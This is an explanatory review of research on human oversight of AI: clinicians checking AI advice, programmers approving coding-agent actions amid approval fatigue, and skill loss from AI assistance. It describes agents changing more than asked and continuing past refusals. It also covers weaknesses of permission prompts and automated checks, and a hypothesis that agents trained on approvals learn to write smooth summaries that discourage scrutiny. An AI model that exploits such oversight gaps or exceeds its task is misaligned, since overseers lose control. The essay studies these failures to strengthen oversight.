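| Suggested category | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 82% with a right suggestion |
| Diagnostic advice | AI-trained doctors | About 62% (estimated) | 91% with sound advice |
| Drafted reply | Primary care doctors | At most 35% for each error | Not measured |

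The correction rate doesn't fall steadily as the system supplies more. A single wrong category misled inexperienced radiologists at least as badly as whole letters misled primary care doctors. The tasks and participants differ too much for an exact ranking, and no experiment here varied how much the system supplied while keeping the error the same. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that a contribution is safe because it is small.

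Sánchez hypothesizes that it matters how easily a clinician can check the advice. A mark on a scan takes a moment to inspect, but checking a diagnosis can require nearly as much reasoning as making one. The hypothesis helps explain why doctors struggled to benefit from GPT-4, but not why radiologists followed wrong categories with the mammogram in front of them. The stage of the task may also matter, because a category, unlike a mark, supplies a conclusion.

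### Do doctors copy what they are shown?

Experiments with planted errors show how doctors can fail, and trials with real patients can show whether AI advice takes over their decisions in ordinary work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

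The researchers then looked for signs that specialists were copying the reports. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the doctors' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

PreA's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on 67 per cent of diagnoses and openly disagreed in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. Without the comparison group, this agreement might look like copying. If doctors had often adopted conclusions they wouldn't have reached alone, their notes on PreA patients should have looked different from those on the comparison group.

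Tao and colleagues call the result compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about individual mistakes, because a few wrong diagnoses accepted among hundreds of notes would hardly affect the overall pattern. The researchers also didn't measure how often doctors corrected a wrong report. The specialists spent only about 15 seconds reading each report, which may have been too little time for it to influence them much.

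### When the AI checks the clinician

Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, examine the patient and type their notes before an AI tool comments on them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The tool, AI Consult, is built on GPT-4o. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and epocrates reports that clinicians choose which of its concerns to act on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the project, says Penda wanted the tool to intervene at key decisions without causing alert fatigue.

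A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose condition she would have missed without the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The tool prompted her to refer him to a specialist, but she made the decision, and the specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used it found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the difference in patient outcomes as not statistically significant. With failures this rare, the trial could have detected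 only a fairly large effect, and many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician decides.

Penda's clinicians kept full responsibility and could ignore the tool. Their plans improved, which suggests that they often took good advice, but an average improvement can't show how often they rejected bad advice. To measure that, researchers need to know what the clinician would have done alone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a field study at two Nigerian clinics, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers draft a care plan for each patient before a language model gave feedback, and then let them revise it. Doctors who had seen the same patients judged both plans without knowing which was which. Comparing the two plans lets researchers count the mistakes that the feedback removed and the mistakes that it introduced.

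### Fewer readings, more cancers found

At Penda, clinicians made better decisions, but patients did not measurably benefit. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists did less of the work and the screening programme found more cancers.

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software rated the risk of each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk ratings. According to Sánchez's account of the results for 105,934 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 under standard reading, and radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower in the AI group.

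More detection would be less reassuring if the single reader was also missing cancers that a second reader would have caught. To check for this, the trial's final results count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI group did no worse, though the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, and the share of healthy women wrongly recalled was no higher with AI. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

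This is much stronger evidence about patients' safety than any experiment with planted errors, but it doesn't show how often radiologists overruled the software. They may have corrected many of its mistakes or very few, because a system that correctly marks enough cancers can increase the total number found even if radiologists miss more of the ones it leaves unmarked. A radiologist still read every scan, but the software determined which women's scans got a second reader.

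A screening service that adopts this arrangement delegates much as the credit manager did with small loans, and a large randomised trial supports the choice. It is uncertain whether its radiologists would still read well without the software, given the colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews. To find out if the software gets worse, the service could send a random sample of low-risk scans to a second radiologist who doesn't know the software's rating. That would use up some of the time saved, but it would show how many cancers the software and the first reader both missed.

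## Is approving an agent's actions a form of control?

Someone who supervises an agent may have to approve its actions one at a time while the agent waits, whereas clinicians and programmers mostly judge an AI's answer or its finished work. In principle, this gives the supervisor strong control, because nothing happens until they agree. But people approve nearly everything, so the approval step protects them only if they refuse the few actions that would do harm.

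### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent may need to read and edit files, install a package and run the program. Before such an action, it can pause and show a permission prompt. The programmer can allow the action once, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about similar actions again. To answer well, the programmer has to work out what the action will do and whether it is part of the task.

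Approval prompts often give users little help in understanding what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine request to run a script but permits whatever code the script contains. A programmer could read the whole command and still lack the understanding that Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

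Users can also face many approval prompts. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, found that a typical session had about four exchanges. Each instruction set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. The number that need approval depends on the user's settings, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

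### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for permission, most of them harmless. It can set in even if the person behaves sensibly at each step. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes 20 seconds, a programmer needs about five and a half hours of checking to find each dangerous command. Clicking "allow" quickly on a harmless request saves time and does no damage, so the programmer learns to do it, much as doctors learn to click past drug alerts after seeing many needless ones.

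Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third of them admitted they had become less careful over time.

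Many people turn off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewing code is no substitute for reviewing actions, because some actions, such as opening a file of passwords,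 leave no trace in the code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent) than those who knew of none (43 per cent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they do not establish cause.

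### How often do people stop a dangerous command?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many click reflexively. Like the loan officer's 98 confirmations, that rate alone can't show whether anyone is checking, because most requests are safe.

The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it planted a request that everyone should have refused. The testers worked on coding in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, although approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

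Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a product to justify. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at stake might have read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and may not have spent months approving harmless prompts, which could have made them look better than ordinary users.

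The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say that it chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands. Some of the 143 may have refused a request now and then without recognising this one as dangerous.

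People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

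| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's experiment, approving every action |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| What they judged | Coding commands | Plain descriptions of everyday actions |
| Requests to refuse | One, partway through a session | 7 of 18 |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The plain descriptions probably helped. But nearly two in five of the requests in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, so people were often reminded that refusing could be right, and the day ended before fatigue had much time to build up. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many travellers would welcome. Anthropic's figure doesn't show that people can't judge an agent's actions, though the conditions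 in which they judged well are far from those of a working programmer.

### Is a plan a better thing to approve?

An agent can present a plan and wait for approval before it starts a larger task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of single actions, and takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely.

A plan seems to suit the decisions people want to make. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Wu and colleagues found that developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky command. A plan lets people catch the first two problems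 early, and they should tire less because there are fewer plans than commands to review.

Rejecting a plan may not mean the same thing as rejecting a command, since a one-line command leaves much less to edit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes joint planning by developers and agents as a way to reach a common understanding. A programmer who likes a plan but wants the tests written first may send it back, and the product could count that edit as a rejection.

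A plan also contains more to object to. If people dislike 3 per cent of an agent's steps, which is how often they refuse single actions, they would find at least one unwelcome step in about 39 per cent of 16-step plans without paying any closer attention. The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence, since real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the gap between the two rates is weak evidence that people review plans more carefully.

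Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or what they did next. Both explanations are probably partly right. Revising a plan is a form of control, and arguably a better one than allowing 40 commands in a row, because the person's reasons change what the agent does. But it isn't evidence that people catch harmful plans. Researchers could test that by showing some people a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step in a single approval prompt.

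*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one command. "Delete the old log files" may be a sensible step in a carefully revised plan, but the command that carries it out may name the wrong folder. Intermediate checks can help catch some of these errors. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it to existing systems' practice of confirming only at the end. These results don't show how many harmful actions people would stop.

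### Do experienced users watch instead?

People can also let an agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

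Anthropic argues that experienced users haven't given up oversight but have moved from approving each action to monitoring and intervening. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Both figures are averages over all users at a given level of experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as the company acknowledges. And users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt.

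Claude sorted users' reasons for interrupting the agent, and spotting a dangerous action was not among the common ones. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Independent records suggest that people correct agents far more often after the work than during it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but pushed back in another 45.7 per cent with corrections, rejections or reports of failure. Correcting code afterwards is often good enough, because developers can restore an earlier version,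 but correction comes too late if the agent has sent an email or destroyed the only copy of a file.

Supervising an agent is also hard when it works quickly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents that operated websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs while supervising, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

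Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. Its later experiment gives the advice some support, because compulsory approval stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. But the claim that monitoring can replace approval is still a reasonable guess, because nobody has planted the same commands in sessions with automatic approval to see whether experienced users interrupt in time.

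### Letting an automated check handle routine actions

One response to approval fatigue is to stop asking users to approve routine actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have by default used an automated check that allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

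The user still sets the task, can revise the plan, and can write rules about what the agent may never do. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user about each action. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside destination, and a user who wants one has to leave this mode or run the command themselves. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

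This is delegation of a whole class of decisions, as when the credit manager lets a model handle small loans. It can be sensible, especially if the user would otherwise click "allow" without reading. The user also learns more from a question that follows a block than from the fortieth request to run a test, because the action has already been flagged as unusual.

But users no longer see what the check wrongly lets through, and the company's definition of "risky" now determines when they hear about a problem. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. If it missed a harmful action in the other 90 per cent, the user would have to notice the damage some other way. A record of the agent's actions would help, and 58 per cent of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed wanted persistent information of this kind. But 42 per cent said they sometimes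 skipped the agent's displayed reasoning for lack of time or energy, so they wouldn't necessarily read a longer log.

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. Someone still has to decide what the agent can reach inside it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well.

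Yan let 35 people define the routine actions themselves by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They saw 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve everything, but they approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. Yet both groups felt about equally in control.

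Their rules may not have caused the difference, because the rules also determined which prompts they saw, and Yan assigned some of the later participants to this group without randomising. The result still counts against the hope that fewer prompts alone will lead people to judge well.

### Redesigning agents around the overseer's attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising agents wears down the attention and judgement that supervision needs. They consider this a more fundamental problem than the number of prompts, and want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

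For the agent, they propose written limits on what it may do without approval, so it saves its questions for decisions that need human judgement. It should finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, so the person can judge them as a whole. Before a consequential action, it should require explicit verification and perhaps offer alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training.

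Under this approach, people still make the consequential decisions, but they are asked less often and given more information. Those decisions might concern changes to the terms of the delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people oversee instead of individual actions. If a programmer asked for one repaired test and the agent now wants to rewrite the whole test suite, the programmer would decide whether to allow it. Developers seem to want this. Among those Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59 per cent of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34 per cent of the rest.

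A refusal would also need a clearer meaning. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish "don't do this" from "don't try this approach at all". They also suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which is hard to tell from a raw command.

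Mitchell and colleagues warn of another problem if developers train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. A tired person may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later versions may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which tire people less but also give them less reason to think. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat a click on "allow" as a preference.

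They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt, though partly by no longer approving actions.

The paper argues from older research on automation and doesn't test its proposed measures together on people supervising agents. The paper acknowledges that some of them have drawbacks. Tracking how quickly people review and how often they disagree is workplace surveillance, and employees who know the measure may learn to satisfy it without thinking harder. The proposals also overlap with the first reply, since they include automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement. An employer could use these checks to let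 reviewers focus on plans and irreversible actions, but it could just as easily give each person more agents to supervise.

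## What happens to people's skills when an assistant does part of the work?

A supervisor who is rested, attentive and free to refuse an agent's action can still approve a bad one because they don't know the work well enough to see what is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can cause this. Engineers give the routine work to a machine and leave a person to watch it and take over when it fails. Without the routine work, the person gets little practice, and when the machine fails, the situation is probably harder than the ones they used to handle every day.

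*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot, because they relied on it too much and needed to stay able to fly when it failed.

Those pilots could already fly by hand, but someone who learns a job with an AI assistant from the first day may never have been able to do it alone. Deskilling means losing a skill one once had, so it covers only the pilots' case. To show it, researchers have to measure people's unaided work before and after they start using AI, whereas showing that AI stops people from learning requires comparing beginners who learn with and without it. People may also keep a skill but give up sooner when a task gets hard, which looks like a loss of ability on a test unless the researchers record who stopped trying.

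### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. All of them had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

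The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met while programming. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors are hard to fix without understanding the library. For example, Trio needs to be given a function that it can run later, and it reports an error if the programmer has already called the function. To fix this, the programmer has to learn how Trio starts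 its tasks. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment randomised access to AI, not the number of errors.

People used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
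| Asked questions at first, then left all the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

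The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI, though the 86 per cent comes from only two people. These results don't show that programmers lose nothing as long as they ask for explanations, because they chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have understood more, or cared more, from the start.

Staying busy doesn't seem to help much if the assistant does the reasoning. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz, even though they sent between 5 and 15 requests each. Retyping the AI's code by hand, which takes longer than pasting it, made no notable difference to quiz scores.

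The session took about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which leave people less to do than a chat assistant does.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* covers 55 computer science students who solved three introductory problems using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users scored 89 per cent on their code and the search users 69 per cent. But when the students answered questions about the tasks without seeing their code, the ChatGPT users scored 41 per cent and the search users 53 per cent. A quiz straight after the task can't show what people remember later, but the gap was similar two days later, when the scores were 39 and 52 per cent.

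Because the gap barely changed, the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less while working, rather than forgotten faster afterward. After two days, 12 of the 29 couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of 26 in the other group. That fits the weaker sense of ownership the ChatGPT users reported.

The students didn't have to solve a new problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who forgot a line of code could still write one. The ChatGPT users spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24. They may have remembered less because they thought less or because they saw the material for less time, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

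One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The exchange went in circles, ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second problem. A learner who wants hints may need a system designed to provide them.

### Answers or hints

Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 assistants with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help, with questions similar to the practice ones. The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had just their books and notes, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat, and some had a tutor version the researchers had built to give hints and withhold the answer.

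The final version of *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in 2025, reports that the ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. The exams were hard, so the 17 per cent gap amounts to about five points, 27 out of 100 compared with 32.

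Bastani and colleagues think the cause was that pupils used the ordinary chat as a crutch. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chat answered only about half of the practice questions correctly, but its logical mistakes, by far the most common kind, made no detectable difference to how pupils did on the matching exam questions.

This study is the clearest evidence that the form of assistance matters, because the researchers assigned the form instead of letting pupils choose it. It doesn't isolate the effect of hints, though, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the ordinary chat lacked. The tutor also only prevented a loss, since its users did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with textbooks but no better on the exam.

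The pupils didn't notice any of this. Those with the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam. The programmers learning Trio may have judged their learning more accurately, since the group without AI reported learning more. Still, a school can't tell whether AI is helping pupils learn by asking them or by looking at their practice scores.

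Learners can lose chances to practice even when no chatbot is involved. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites research on robotic surgery, where the expert at the console controls the procedure and needs less help from a trainee. Trainees could no longer learn to operate through the approved methods, and some found their own ways to learn.

### Do experts lose skills they already had?

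In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Sánchez reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

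The study was observational, and Sánchez treats it as a warning sign rather than proof. A comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes, such as healthier patients or busier clinics. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched less carefully once they were used to the AI's marks. Their attention might recover sooner than a lost skill would.

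A separate trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
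|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' gain in the top row almost disappeared once the researchers took account of who had done each examination. The three of them who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period, so the 36.3 per cent comes mostly from doctors who had always found more. The row is therefore weak evidence that the less experienced doctors learned something from the AI and kept it. A similar shift in who did the examinations could also make the Polish figures overstate or understate any change in skill.

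The Norwegian trial is also inconclusive. For its experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93, where 1 means no change, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so a loss that large looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. Those doctors also hadn't found more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

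In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, many no larger than 5 millimetres. The Norwegian researchers didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so they could have missed a decline in how well doctors spot the growths they most rely on AI to find.

AI might even help trainees learn what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The comparison used past records of only six doctors, so those who trained with AI may simply have been better doctors. The idea is still reasonable, because a trainee sees the polyp when the software marks it and can learn from it, whereas a pupil who is given the answer to a maths problem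 may not see how to reach it.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) recorded both whether people succeeded and whether they stopped trying. In three experiments, 1,222 online participants worked on fraction or reading problems. Some could use GPT-5 while they worked, and in the fraction experiments the researchers had given it the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

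| Results on the last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by asking it for the answers. The final analysis left out 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems between the groups shrank from 17 points in the first experiment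 to 6 in the second, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in scores in each experiment, even assuming people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong. They hadn't necessarily lost any skill, because the people they were compared with had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, and may have improved.

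In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the people who had never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test. But the people with AI chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of the six groups of Trio users. The experiment adds to the Turkish study because this assistant had the right solutions and the people who used it still did worse afterwards.

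Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. They tested neither explanation. A more ordinary explanation is that participants, who were paid a fixed fee, saw little point in doing by hand what a machine had just done in seconds. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next morning or build up over months of use.

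If working with an assistant makes people give up sooner on difficult tasks, and that effect lasts, it could weaken oversight even among people who know their work well. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on tasks where they fixed a silent defect than on those where they missed it. A reviewer who abandons difficult checks sooner would probably miss more defects.

### When people keep what they learned

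Customer-service workers seem to have learned from their AI assistant. Yao summarises research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at a call centre, where generative AI had raised the productivity of new and less skilled workers most. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. Customers often ask similar questions, so a worker who has seen a good answer can probably use it again. A programmer who receives a finished function may have less to reuse.

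Other workers lost their new abilities when they no longer had AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton for this reason.

A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also reviews, found signs of both effects. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but they were more likely to score either poorly or well than those who hadn't. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, a firm that looked only at the juniors' average score would miss both effects.

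Yao looked for a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised, assuming that those working with an assistant would solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts overall and do less rapid debugging. After ChatGPT's release, most users who fitted this pattern more closely improved more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in fit was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 per cent of the average gain.

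By contrast, users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among those who had started recently and reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with somewhat higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline and the result could be due to chance.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice for them, while admitting those who use it as a practice aid. The data fit this interpretation, but the measure is weak because a programmer who is simply getting better will also solve more problems on the first attempt. The change in habits also doesn't line up neatly with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT.

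Chess is easier to interpret. Research that Yao cites found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computer replaced the opponent, and the players still had to find their own moves.

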